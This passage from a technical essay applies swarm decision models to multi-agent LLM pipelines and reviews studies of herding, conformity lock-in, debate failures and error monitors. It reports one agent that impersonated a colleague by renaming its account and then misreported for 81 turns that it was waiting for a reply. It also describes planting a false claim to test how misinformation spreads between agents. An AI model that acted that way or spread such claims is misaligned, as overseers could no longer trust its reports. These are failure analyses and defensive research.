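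Cross-inhibition was also faster in most conditions, and its decision time hardly changed as the swarm grew, while direct switching slowed down. But cross-inhibition sometimes produced a clear majority for the worse option. Without outside influences, direct switching was usually more accurate. Moderate outside influence could make cross-inhibition more accurate, because it removed the stable majority for the worse option. Too much outside influence weakened agreement again.

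Zakir and colleagues recommend cross-inhibition for swarms that must act without human help. They see an advantage in direct switching when the robots report to a human operator, who can tell from a narrow or unstable majority that the choice is difficult. The same reasoning applies to AI agents. A rule that turns every close contest into a clear majority may hide the cases that most need a person's attention.

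Designers must also decide whether a few stop signals should have any effect. In most models, inhibition rises in proportion to the number of bees that signal. March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel (2024), in *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making*, instead gave signals little effect until a site had the support of about 30 percent of the group. With sites of quality 9 and 10, this produced stronger majorities in less time, but the group chose the better site less often because whichever site reached the threshold first could suppress the other, regardless of quality.

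March-Pons and colleagues judged the change an overall improvement. Their score multiplies the final support for the better site by the probability of choosing it, then divides by the time taken, so halving the time makes up for halving that probability. That may be reasonable for two similar nest sites, but a team that could lose customer records would need a different score.

### An uncommitted state for AI agents

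In an ordinary debate, an agent that reads a rival's answer can adopt it at once, much like a robot in the voter model. A debate that faithfully copied cross-inhibition would separate giving up one answer from accepting another. An objection could make an agent uncommitted, but the agent would need further evidence before it voted again.

Suppose two of the five agents in the payment outage support a restart, two want to undo the latest release, and the fifth is undecided. A supporter of the restart points out that the errors began four minutes before the release went live. An agent that supports undoing the release checks the timestamps, confirms this and withdraws its vote. It doesn't switch its vote to the restart, because ruling out the release as the cause doesn't show that a restart would work. It first has to make a new check, such as looking at the servers' memory use, and may then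 support any of the three fixes.

The software would enforce this in four steps:

1. It records each agent's choice, or marks the agent as uncommitted, along with the main evidence for that choice.
2. If no fix reaches the quorum, it asks supporters of each leading fix for one specific objection to the other. The objection must address the recorded evidence and must not recommend the sender's own fix.
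3. The recipient checks the objection. If it undermines the recorded evidence, the recipient becomes uncommitted and its vote no longer counts.
4. An uncommitted agent examines one of the fixes by itself, with fixes that have more supporters more likely to come up. It votes again only if it finds new evidence.

The fourth step corresponds to recruitment, since popular fixes attract more inspections but not automatic votes. The software should count the quorum as a share of all agents, including uncommitted ones. Otherwise, objections could leave only one committed agent, which would then meet the quorum by itself. The software should also deliver objections one at a time, because if both sides withdrew at once, the group would have to start again.

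In this procedure, an objection goes only to a supporter of a competing option and can only remove support. A typical critic, by contrast, comments on every proposal, suggests improvements or argues for an alternative, and its message may move an agent straight to a rival answer. In the bee model, equal sites stay deadlocked if scouts give stop signals to every dancer they meet, including supporters of their own site, because the larger side then loses more members. A critic that is equally harsh on all proposals may likewise fail to break a tie.

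A bee's stop signal contains no reason, so a dancing bee can respond only to how many signals she receives. An AI agent can check the reason for an objection, so ten repetitions of a weak objection should count no more than one. If the group has to become more decisive as time runs out, the software can request more objections per round without accepting weaker evidence.

Whether this improves accuracy depends on how well agents tell sound objections from unsound ones. Suppose ten agents are evenly split between a right fix and a wrong one. If sound objections persuade 80 percent of the wrong fix's supporters to drop it, and unsound objections persuade 20 percent of the right fix's supporters to drop it, the right fix leads four to one. If both rates are 60 percent, the group has used tokens and is still tied, at two to two. A team can measure both rates on past incidents, and again whenever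 it changes models.

#### Small groups and simpler tie-breaks

The bee equations describe large populations, but AI groups often have fewer than ten members. In a small group, chance alone soon breaks a tie. Suppose four agents are split two to two between equal options, and in each step one random agent hears another's opinion. Reaching full agreement takes seven steps on average if agents switch directly, and about 14 if they first become uncommitted, as in cross-inhibition. Cross-inhibition is faster than direct switching only in larger groups, where direct switching slows down.

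A group with a central coordinator can be even faster. If two options are equally good, the software can pick one at random, which is also what the model swarm ends up doing. If one is easier for the team to reverse, the software can pick that one. For a group of five, the main reason to use an uncommitted state is therefore to make agents gather new evidence before they vote again. The case for cross-inhibition itself is stronger in large groups where agents communicate only with their neighbours and no coordinator counts votes.

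Before breaking a tie, the software should also check that the agents have seen the same evidence and that both options are acceptable. Agents may disagree because they hold different evidence, and sharing it could resolve the tie. If neither option meets a minimum standard, the group should look for a third, as the swarm does when both sites are poor.

### Related tests on language models

No published experiment appears to have tested this procedure on language-model agents by comparing a group in which targeted objections make rivals uncommitted with one in which agents switch directly. Two systems from 2026 are similar in name or inspiration, but neither includes this test.

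In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite research on bee swarms and train agents to coordinate through messages to their neighbours. An agent can form a commitment and revise it when messages conflict. The messages record how much support and conflict a claim has met, and expire after a while. On a test in which 64 agents had to combine their private information, Waggle succeeded 58.2 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent for simpler methods. This suggests that agents can coordinate through commitments they can revise. But Waggle has no explicit rule that an objection must make a rival drop its commitment, and it combines several other features, so the result doesn't measure what inhibition contributes.

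*Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Siboni, Springer and Rostami, 2026) uses "inhibition" differently, to mean suppressing repeated information. When an agent's message restates a piece of evidence, the paper's software forwards the original sentence once per round to each agent that lacks it. The software leaves out the sender's reasoning and answer, and it doesn't consider which option anyone supports.

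This method raised accuracy by 39 to 77 percentage points over ordinary message passing and used 10 to 46 percent fewer tokens. The tasks suited it, because each agent held part of the necessary evidence and the evidence they all shared pointed to a wrong answer or to none. The result is still relevant to deadlocks because it shows how much a group can gain by giving its members the evidence they lack before they try to change one another's minds. Siboni and colleagues' software could do this first, and targeted objections could follow if the group remained split.

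A test of cross-inhibition would give several versions of a group the same budget of model calls. In one version, agents could switch to a rival answer immediately. In another, they would become uncommitted and make a new check. A third would allow direct switching but require the same new check, to show whether any gain came from the uncommitted state or only from the extra evidence. A simple vote with a random tie-break would be the baseline. The cases should include two good options, two poor options with a better one that appears late, and questions with a single right answer, because the bee model predicts a benefit mainly in the first two.

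## Preventing and undoing lock-in on a bad option

A group that has reached its quorum may have settled on the wrong option, or on one that was right until the situation changed. Lock-in means that the group stays committed to an option after better options or contrary evidence become available. It comes from the same positive feedback that lets a group decide quickly, so most ways of preventing it make decisions somewhat slower or less stable.

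### Trails that outlast their usefulness

Foraging ants mark their routes with pheromone, a scent that attracts other ants, which then add more of it. A colony with a well-marked long trail to food may keep using it after a shorter path opens, because the new path has no scent.

Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) studied this feedback in the ant *Lasius niger*. When colonies had two paths of different lengths to a feeding area, a large majority of foragers ended up on the shorter one. Small differences in traffic appeared first, mainly because some ants turned back partway, and trail-laying then amplified these differences. Individual foragers showed no significant tendency to reuse their previous path. The colony's choice was therefore stored mostly in the trail, so replacing the foragers would probably not have changed it.

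Whether an ant colony can switch to a better path depends partly on how fast its pheromone fades. Suppose ten ants a minute choose between an old long path and a new short one. Each ant adds one unit of pheromone if it takes the long path and two if it takes the short one. The chance of choosing a path is proportional to (20 + p)², where p is the pheromone on that path and 20 is the attraction of an unmarked path. The long path starts with as much pheromone as ten ants a minute can maintain.

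| Pheromone lost per minute | Ants that eventually take the short path |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 99% |
| 25% | 95% |
| 50% | 84% |

When the scent fades at a rate of 5 percent, traffic on the long path keeps its scent so strong that almost no ants try the short one. A rate of 10 percent weakens the long path's scent enough for most ants to switch to the short path. With faster fading, the ants still switch, but the majority on the short path is smaller because neither path can build up much scent.

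A running count of endorsements is like an ant trail that never fades. Making endorsements expire may not solve this if agents renew them just because the option is popular, as the ants do at 5 percent.

Grüter, Schürch and colleagues (2012) note in *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants* that laboratory ant colonies have often failed to adjust when conditions changed. They found that crowding at a food source can restore the colonies' ability to adjust by counteracting recruitment. AI agents don't naturally crowd each other in this way, since a hundred of them can read the same log without interfering with one another. Software could create a similar effect by limiting how many agents may examine the same fix at once.

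### How early popularity spread among 168,480 agents

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, published in October 2026, tested whether language models also turn a chance early lead into lasting popularity. The experiment adapted Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people sampled and downloaded unfamiliar songs on parallel websites. Some sites showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

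The researchers generated 48 new songs and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. The agents acted one after another and never exchanged messages.

For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 separate "worlds". In one, 1,440 agents chose without seeing how many recommendations each song had received. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each, who could see the counts so far. Eight of these worlds listed the song titles in random order, and the other eight ranked them by recommendations. The experiment used 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all.

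To measure how far visible counts shifted the group's choices, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p × ln(p / q), summed over all songs,

where p is a song's share of recommendations in a world with counts and q is its share in the independent world. D is zero if the shares are identical. It grows faster than the shift itself. If two songs would split the recommendations evenly without counts, a 90–10 split gives a D about 18 times as large as a 60–40 split does.

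The models' average divergence was about nine times the corresponding human figure when agents saw only counts, and four times when the titles were also ranked. These ratios indicate a much larger shift among agents, but not that nine or four times as many changed their choices. Ranking increased divergence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 65 percent on average.

#### What the first 30 agents predicted

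The researchers also compared two predictors of a song's popularity. The first was its share in the independent world, which measures its appeal without social influence. The second was its share among the first 30 agents in the same world, which they correlated with its share among all later agents. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Group | Independent appeal, counts only | Independent appeal, counts and ranking | First 30, counts only | First 30, counts and ranking |
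|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

When people saw only counts, independent appeal predicted popularity much better than the choices of the first 30 participants did. Among the models, the choices of the first 30 agents were the better predictor in 12 of 13 cases with counts alone and in all 13 with ranking. The most extreme case was the small model Gemma 3 4B with ranked titles, where popularity had a correlation of 0.998 with the first 30 agents' choices and 0.118 with independent appeal.

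The gap between the two predictors is better evidence of herding than a high correlation with the first 30 agents, because agents with the same strong tastes would resemble one another even without herding. With ranked titles, the gap averaged 0.19 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 0.60 for the other eight.

Reasoning models also diverged less from independent judgement. Non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far with counts alone and 3.2 times as far with ranking. GPT-5 came close to the human figure with ranked titles, but GPT-5 nano, a smaller reasoning model, did not. Models with higher scores on a general capability index tended to herd less. The comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from those of size and training, and newer models are already in use.

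#### Whether popularity corrected itself

A chance early lead does less damage if later choices undo it. To test for this, the researchers compared the earlier and later halves of each world's recommendations with the independent ranking. In the human data, the later half agreed better in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with counts alone and from 0.58 to 0.66 with ranking.

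The models showed no such consistent improvement. Some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others moved away, and with ranked titles the average change was close to zero. The rankings might still have self-corrected in longer runs.

One reason may be that an agent could recommend only songs whose lyrics it had read, and the counts influenced which four it read. A good song that few agents picked early on had little chance to recover. When agents could pick 12 songs instead of four, divergence fell and parallel worlds became more alike, though the main patterns remained. This suggests that an operations team needs to do more than require every agent to inspect a fix before endorsing it if popularity determines which fixes the agents inspect.

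The experiment has no correct answer, so it measures departures from independent taste rather than mistakes. A group of agents with bad taste could improve by following the crowd. Each world used only one model, and no agent could revise its choice. The comparison with humans is also inexact, because the people in Music Lab listened to different songs, chose how many to try and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. The differences among the 13 models are more reliable, since all the models had the same songs and instructions.

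### Groups trapped against their members' preferences

In the song experiment, each agent acted once. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) let agents revise their opinions many times and found that a group could still remain on the side its members would otherwise reject.

Their simulated groups usually had 50 copies of one model. At each step, the software picked one agent at random, showed it the other agents' current opinions but not its own, and asked which of two opinions it supported. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political, such as "globalism" and "nationalism".

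Let m be the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. The probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

Here β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own preference, with positive values favouring the first opinion. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1.

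Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.2. If the others are evenly split, an agent chooses the first opinion 69 percent of the time. If 90 percent of the others support the second, it chooses the first only 8 percent of the time. Two large groups whose agents all have this same preference can therefore settle on different opinions. A group that starts evenly split will settle on the first, but one that starts with more than about 72 percent support for the second will settle with 94 percent supporting it.

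Such a trap exists only if β is greater than 1 and the preference is weak enough:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh(√(1 − 1/β)).

At β = 2 the limit is 0.27. If h were 0.3, an agent in an evenly split group would choose the first opinion 77 percent of the time, and even a group that started out unanimous for the second would switch to the first. A fairly small change in the agents' preference can therefore determine whether the group recovers.

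De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs were in the trap region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. When they then started groups with 95 percent support for the opinion the agents disfavoured, the formula predicted well which groups would stay with that opinion.

A temporary disturbance can also lock a group into a bad option. In one test, researchers added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and then removed them, and the group kept the stubborn agents' opinion. On another question, where the preference was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For some pairs of opinions, a share of stubborn agents below 10 percent was enough to cause a lasting change. No agent remembered its earlier choices, so the effect persisted through the group's current state, as it did with the ants'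 trail.

Small groups escape such traps by chance sooner than large ones. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, five agents that all start on the disfavoured option need about 84 updates, or 17 per agent, before a majority supports the other one. But most debates end after a few rounds, so even a group this small would usually still choose the disfavoured option.

These agents had only their peers' opinions to go on, which probably made them conform more than agents with logs to read. This may also explain why the two studies conflict. De Marzo and colleagues report that more advanced models follow majorities more closely, while the song experiment found less herding in more capable models. The song agents had lyrics to judge, and the reasoning models could think before answering, whereas De Marzo and colleagues switched reasoning off or minimized it. A capable model may follow the majority when it has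 no other information but rely on its own assessment when it does. A team can estimate β and h for its own task with invented peer votes, as described earlier for the quorum response.

### When the right answer changes

A group's commitment can also become wrong later. In the payment outage, a restart might fix a memory problem in the morning but do nothing for a database failure in the afternoon. *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making* (Kong, Leonard and Hein, 2026) models groups that have to track such changes.

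In their model, the true state switches between +1 and −1. Each agent makes a noisy observation o of the state and receives messages from k neighbours. It then forms the estimate

(o + ω × the sum of the messages) / (1 + kω),

where ω is the weight of one neighbour's message relative to the agent's own observation. In the version most relevant to voting, agents send only +1 or −1.

When the state has just changed to +1 but all of an agent's neighbours still report −1, the agent switches only if its own observation is greater than ω times its number of neighbours. Observations average +1, and in one analysis they had a standard deviation of 2.24. With eight neighbours and ω = 0.5, the observation has to exceed 4, which happens 9 percent of the time. With ω = 1 it has to exceed 8, which happens less than 0.1 percent of the time. In a group of 512 such agents, about 46 would switch at once if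 ω = 0.5, and usually one or none if ω = 1.

In the simulations, some social influence improved accuracy by averaging out the noise in individual observations. When the weight given to social influence passed a critical value, accuracy fell abruptly and the group stopped responding to changes, because neighbours' outdated messages outweighed the correct observations that members were still receiving. A version based on ant trails behaved the same way.

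The collapse did not occur when agents shared their raw observations or exact estimates with all their neighbours. Allowing three or five possible messages instead of two made it less severe. AI agents can easily send more than a vote, so a designer could have them report a probability or the relevant log lines. But detailed messages gave no protection when each agent paid attention only to the few strongest ones it received. An orchestrator that forwards only the most confident reports it receives could create the same problem.

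Agents with few neighbours were usually the first to notice a change. With ω = 1 and only two neighbours, an agent in the example above would switch 33 percent of the time. Kong and colleagues used this to design a remedy in which agents occasionally learned whether their last action had been right. If it had been wrong, an agent began ignoring its neighbours, or began listening to them again if it had been ignoring them. The resulting mix of listening and ignoring agents let the group follow changes across a wide range of social weights, though its peak accuracy was slightly lower. The agents that kept listening benefited most, because some of their neighbours were now reporting what they had seen for themselves.

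The remedy needs feedback from outside the group. For the payment service, that feedback could be the share of payments that go through after a fix. The model's agents follow a fixed formula, so its critical weights do not apply directly to language models.

### Keeping early support from deciding the outcome

The simplest protection, suggested earlier, is to let agents share candidate fixes but hide all verdicts and counts until each agent has recorded its own judgement. This removes the signal that set off the cascades in the song experiment, but it also prevents the group from directing its search towards the fixes that early findings favour.

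If agents do need to see counts, the software can still shuffle the order of the options, which adds almost no overhead. It can also assign each agent some of the fixes to examine, so that unpopular ones are also considered properly. Assigning fixes uses more tokens, including some on fixes that really are poor.

Delaying social influence may also help. In *Bayesian Decentralized Decision-making for Multi-Robot Systems*, simulated robots had to judge which of two areas was safer by how often hazardous events occurred in each. They ignored the majority until they had made at least eight observations of each area. The researchers added this rule after preliminary tests, to prevent a few unusual early observations from biasing the whole swarm. The delay exposes robots to more hazards before they can learn from one another. Agents repairing a payment service would likewise spend longer reading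 logs while customers wait.

### Looking again at rejected options

Once a group has chosen, its members usually stop examining the alternatives, so they may never see evidence that the choice was wrong. A designer can reserve one agent to keep testing rejected options. Similarly, to keep a swarm responsive when the quality of the options changes, robotics researchers have used stubborn robots and robots that sometimes change their opinion spontaneously.

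In the payment outage, four agents could carry out the restart while the fifth keeps checking the latest release and the database. The model by Kong and colleagues suggests that this fifth agent should see few of the others' verdicts. The agent should also report evidence rather than argue for a fixed position, because De Marzo and colleagues showed that stubborn agents can themselves trap a group.

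Reserving an agent leaves one fewer to work on the chosen fix, which is a fifth of this group's capacity. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the choice is to be wrong and how soon the error would show up anyway. The group can just wait if a failed restart would become obvious within a minute, but a reserved agent is much more valuable if a bad fix would silently corrupt payment records for hours. If the reserved agent's vote still counts, the designer also has to avoid a unanimity rule, which would let this agent block every decision.

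### Expiry and conflict in Waggle

In September 2026, Zou and colleagues tested expiry and reopening together on language-model agents. They used Waggle, the system from the previous section. Its messages, called traces, record support, conflict and how new a claim is, and then expire.

The software lets an agent write a new trace only if it matches the agent's own evidence. An agent can also pass on a neighbour's trace but cannot increase its recorded support, so repeating a claim doesn't make it look better supported. Each time an agent passes on a trace, the trace loses some of its remaining lifetime.

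To test whether groups would reopen a decision, the researchers introduced evidence that contradicted a commitment the agents had already made. A group recovered if it reopened the decision in response and then reached a new answer that the evidence supported. Groups recovered in 80.0 percent of cases when their training had only imitated a teacher model's decisions, and in 88.5 percent after Waggle's full training, which taught agents to make the same decision when only names or message order changed and to predict how nearby traces would develop. Fully trained groups also cleared outdated traces sooner and sent fewer messages.

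That comparison measures the effect of training, because both groups used the same rules for traces. Its result is somewhat uncertain, since one of the partly trained versions varied by 9.4 percentage points between training runs. To test the effect of the rules, the researchers removed them one at a time. Recovery collapsed when they removed either the handling of conflict or the ability to reverse a commitment. When they removed expiry, most groups still recovered but took longer to form a new answer and clear the old traces.

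Contrary evidence seems to matter more than expiry for lock-in, since expiry mainly removes support that nobody has renewed. A team that can build only one of the two mechanisms should probably start with a rule that lets verified contrary evidence suspend a commitment. Waggle's agents worked on benchmark tasks where software could check claims against the evidence, which is harder when the evidence is an ambiguous server log. Waggle also has no complete defence against malicious messages, so an attacker could try to reopen sound decisions with false evidence.

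### Why easier reopening brings back indecision

A group that reopens decisions easily will also reopen good ones. Suppose agents vote independently, each is right 70 percent of the time, and the group commits when one fix leads by four votes. The agents keep checking and voting afterwards, and the software reopens the decision if the lead falls by a set amount.

| Fall in the lead that reopens the decision | Right decisions reopened at some point | Mean further votes before a wrong decision reopens |
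|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 43% | 2.5 |
| 2 votes | 18% | 5.0 |
| 3 votes | 8% | 7.5 |
| 4 votes | 3% | 10.0 |

Reopening a decision after a single contrary vote catches mistakes quickly but disrupts 43 percent of right decisions. Since about 97 percent of decisions are right, the group would reopen more than 12 right ones for every wrong one. Even if the software waits until contrary votes have erased the lead, half of the decisions it reopens will have been right, because the votes are then tied.

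The group has the opposite problem, changing its decision too slowly, if an option's lead can grow without limit. If the situation changes when one fix leads by 20 votes, agents with the same accuracy will need another 50 votes on average to cancel that lead. The robots in the hazard experiment avoided this by judging their certainty from only their ten most recent observations. Software can count only recent votes, or restart the count when a new alarm shows that conditions have changed. Both methods discard old evidence that may still be valid.

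If endorsements expire, a group can become undecided even when all its agents agree. Suppose five agents recheck a fix at random times, every ten minutes on average, and always endorse it again. With a quorum of three, the fix has enough current endorsements 98 percent of the time if each lasts 20 minutes, 74 percent if each lasts ten, and only 31 percent if each lasts five. Endorsements therefore need to last considerably longer than the average time between checks, or the software has to request a new check before they expire.

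Decisions are especially unstable when the same threshold is used for committing and reopening. The simulated robots chose an area when their estimates of the two areas were clearly separate and withdrew the choice when the estimates overlapped again, so a robot near that boundary could repeatedly choose and withdraw. Setting the two thresholds apart prevents much of this. For example, the group might commit at a lead of four but reopen only when the lead falls to one.

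The gap between the thresholds should be larger when switching is more disruptive. While a fix is running on one test server, the group can abandon it after one well-supported objection. Once the company has moved every payment to the backup database, moving back could cause a second outage, so the group needs stronger evidence to reverse the decision. It can still pause further changes and collect that evidence as soon as a serious objection appears.

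## Diagnosing decision failures in agent pipelines

The remedies in the earlier sections suit different failures, and the wrong one can make a system worse. For example, requiring more agreement only slows down a group whose members all make the same mistake. An auditor can rarely identify the failure from the final answer, so they have to work from the logs.

Suppose all five agents in the payment outage settled on a restart when the latest release was the cause. If all five chose the restart in their independent votes, they probably shared an error. If the first votes were three to two and the two dissenters switched without checking anything new, the group reached premature consensus. If log entries pointing to the release arrived after the decision and nobody acted on them, the group was locked into its decision. If an agent summarised the logs for the others and left out the release,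 the mistake began before the group started to decide.

| Failure | Symptom in the logs | Likely mechanism | Measurement | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | Agents agree quickly and cite no new check | Agents treat agreement as evidence | Share of decisions with a new check before agreement | Require a check before the group commits |
| Deadlock or oscillation | Votes stay split, or the leading option keeps changing | Agents hold different evidence or copy each other's last answers | Rounds spent split and changes of leader | Share the missing evidence, then break the tie |
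| Split action | Agents carry out different options | Some agents act before they receive the group's decision | Actions that don't match the recorded decision | Let one component start all actions |
| Lock-in | The choice stands after contrary evidence arrives | Old support outweighs new evidence | Time from contrary evidence to a review | Let verified contrary evidence suspend the decision |
| Shared error | Independent votes agree on the same wrong option | Agents share training or a misleading source | How often pairs of agents make the same mistake | Add different evidence or a different model |
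| Waiting on the slowest agent | Most of the delay comes after most answers are in | The software waits for everyone | Time between the deciding answer and the last one | Proceed at the quorum, with a time limit |
| Early error passed downstream | Later messages repeat a claim that nobody checked | Agents treat what they receive as fact | Steps between the error and its detection | Check key claims at each handover |

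### What 3,211 failed debates had in common

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied how often such failures occur in debates. They ran 7,300 tasks in areas including medicine, finance, ethics and coding, using open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. In most tasks, three, five or seven agents debated for up to five rounds, including a first round in which they answered separately. The groups gave a wrong final answer on 3,543 tasks, and 3,211 of these debates had lasted more than one round.

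GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, summarised each failed debate and proposed labels for what had gone wrong, with evidence from the transcript. The researchers merged similar labels and sorted them into six broad categories. To check this, three people reviewed each of 200 randomly chosen failures. They first described the errors without seeing the labels, and 93 percent of the errors they described matched a label. Compared with the reviewers' agreed labels, the automatic labels had an F1 score of 0.84 out of 1. F1 penalises both missing and surplus labels.

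Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that ended with a correct answer and compared them with the 2,277 failures on tasks other than coding.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning errors | 35% | 35% |
| Errors in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination failures | 14% | 53% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

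Persistent wrong framing means agents keep a mistaken interpretation of the question after someone offers a correction or an alternative. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and unsuccessful groups, which suggests that successful groups recovered from their mistakes.

The comparison probably exaggerates some of the differences. The model that labelled the failures was given the outcome of the debates, while the one that labelled the successes was not. Persistent wrong framing is also unlikely in a successful debate almost by definition, because a group that keeps a wrong interpretation seldom reaches the right answer.

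In another part of the study, a model that did not know the outcomes labelled 152 pairs of debates, each with one right and one wrong debate on the same question. It found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between right and wrong outcomes. Much of the gap between 71 and 20 percent may therefore come from harder questions and the labelling method. A group that reaches premature consensus has not checked its answer, but the answer may still be right.

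#### After agents first read their peers

Errors were most frequent in the second round, when agents had just read one another's answers. Reasoning and framing mistakes were more common in the first round, consensus failures became more common in the second, and failures to recover made up a larger share of errors in later rounds. An auditor with little time should therefore start by comparing each agent's first two answers.

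Premature consensus also tended to come before other errors. After it appeared, agents ignored a tool's result in 12 percent of debates, 2.8 times as often as at the same stage of debates without it. They ignored a correction in 17 percent, 1.6 times as often. This order doesn't prove that early agreement caused the later errors, since a difficult question could cause both.

The agents' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether a debate had reached the right answer. By the final round, it had risen by an average of 10 points, to 89 out of 100, in debates that ended with a wrong answer, and by 6 points, to 93, in those that ended with a right one.

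#### What happened to correct minorities

In some debates, only a minority of agents gave the right answer at first. For each group size, the table shows the share of all debates in which such a minority prevailed.

| Agents | Correct minority prevailed | Correct minority lost | Share of correct minorities that prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9% | 11.4% | 41% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 14.7% | 22% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 17.7% | 12% |

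A lone agent in a group of seven has more peers to persuade, so some decline is expected. But a team that adds agents hoping one will spot the answer also needs a way to keep the others from outvoting that agent. On the ethics questions, correct minorities prevailed in 2 percent of debates and lost in 29 percent.

Pitre and colleagues conclude that debate tends to preserve the majority's answer. In their data, it also often helped. The first majority was right in 39 percent of all debates, and the final answer was right in 56 percent. Accuracy rose from 54 to 66 percent on the general knowledge questions but fell from 71 to 62 percent on the ethics questions.

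Part of the overall gain may be an artefact. Accuracy on the medical questions rose from 7 to 63 percent, but 7 percent is implausibly low for these models on a multiple-choice test. About half of the medical debates included an agent that gave no answer at some point, so the study may have counted groups with missing answers as wrong majorities. An audit should count groups with no clear first majority separately.

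#### What changed the failure rate

The researchers compared groups that answered the same questions and differed in only one design choice. Giving agents access to retrieved documents cut the failure rate from 75 to 36 percent on two sets of questions that required facts from several documents. Increasing the group from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures. The larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often overruled correct minorities and failed to recover after an agent gave no answer. Adding a supervisor reduced oscillation but not failures overall, and assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect.

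On these questions, better evidence helped far more than changing the group structure. Retrieval would probably help less on tasks where the agents already have all the relevant facts.

### A monitor that warns before an error

Pitre and colleagues also tried to predict errors one round before the errors began. They trained a model on 40 features of each debate, such as how evenly the votes were split and how many agents had just changed their answers. The model did not use the text of the messages. The table shows how it performed on the 304 paired debates, with each pair left out of training when it was tested.

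| Error | Warnings that were right | Errors caught in advance | Accuracy | Accuracy if it never warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 60% | 69% | 66% | 56% |
| Failed recovery after disagreement | 52% | 70% | 58% | 55% |
| Failed recovery after a missing answer | 88% | 74% | 89% | 69% |

The results are more modest than the "very high recall" claimed in the paper's introduction, which would mean that the monitors catch nearly all errors. A simple rule that warned whenever agents disagreed did catch 97 percent of premature consensus, but it also warned in most debates that had no premature consensus, so only 45 percent of its warnings were right.

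The trained monitor's figures imply that it gave a false alarm in about 36 percent of the debates without premature consensus. In a system where 10 percent of debates have the problem, about one warning in six would be right. That may be acceptable if a warning triggers a quick log query, but not if it calls an engineer at night. The study did not measure whether acting on the warnings improved the final answers.

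A team may not need a trained model for missing answers. A rule that warned whenever an agent gave no answer caught 92 percent of the later failures, and 74 percent of its warnings were right.

### Failures outside debates

In an agent pipeline, agents pass work, verdicts or summaries to one another before the system acts. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues closely read 150 records from such systems to build a taxonomy of failures called MAST, then used it to label more than 1,600 records from seven popular frameworks. MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups: flawed design or instructions, agents working at cross-purposes, and poor checking of results. In one breakdown cited by *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), the first group accounted for about 42 percent of failures and the second for 37 percent.

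These shares don't show which failures a particular system will have. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a team can't predict from a system's design which of the 14 failure types is most likely. Teams therefore need logs, but these can be hard to interpret. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed runs often finish without an error message, and that models asked to judge the same failure may disagree about its cause.

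#### Evidence that nobody used

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the first error that led to the failure. This error typically appeared 18 percent of the way through the run, long before any visible symptom. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31 percent of runs, but no response removed the error.

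In one case, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The useful evidence is near the beginning of the run, where the agent renamed the account and chose the wrong recipient, so an auditor who looked only at the end would see what looked like an unresponsive colleague.

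A language model, Claude, labelled these runs, and the study included no successful runs, so it can't rule out that successful agents sometimes overlook contrary evidence too. Still, the results suggest that an auditor should search backwards from a failure for the first unsupported claim, then forwards for evidence that should have corrected it. Restoring the agents to their state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others they would have repeated a faulty plan.

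#### How one false claim spreads

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false claim in six agent frameworks and tracked it from message to message. The claim was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted it, even where some agents were assigned to review the work.

They model the spread in much the same way as an infection. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the false claim in round t, then

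s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − β × s_j(t))].

The product Π covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the probability that one such message persuades an agent to adopt the claim, and δ is the probability that an agent drops it in a given round. When all agents could read one another, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With these values, an agent that reads three peers who all hold the claim has a 75 percent chance of adopting it in one round, but an agent that has adopted it has only a 2.5 percent chance per round of dropping it.

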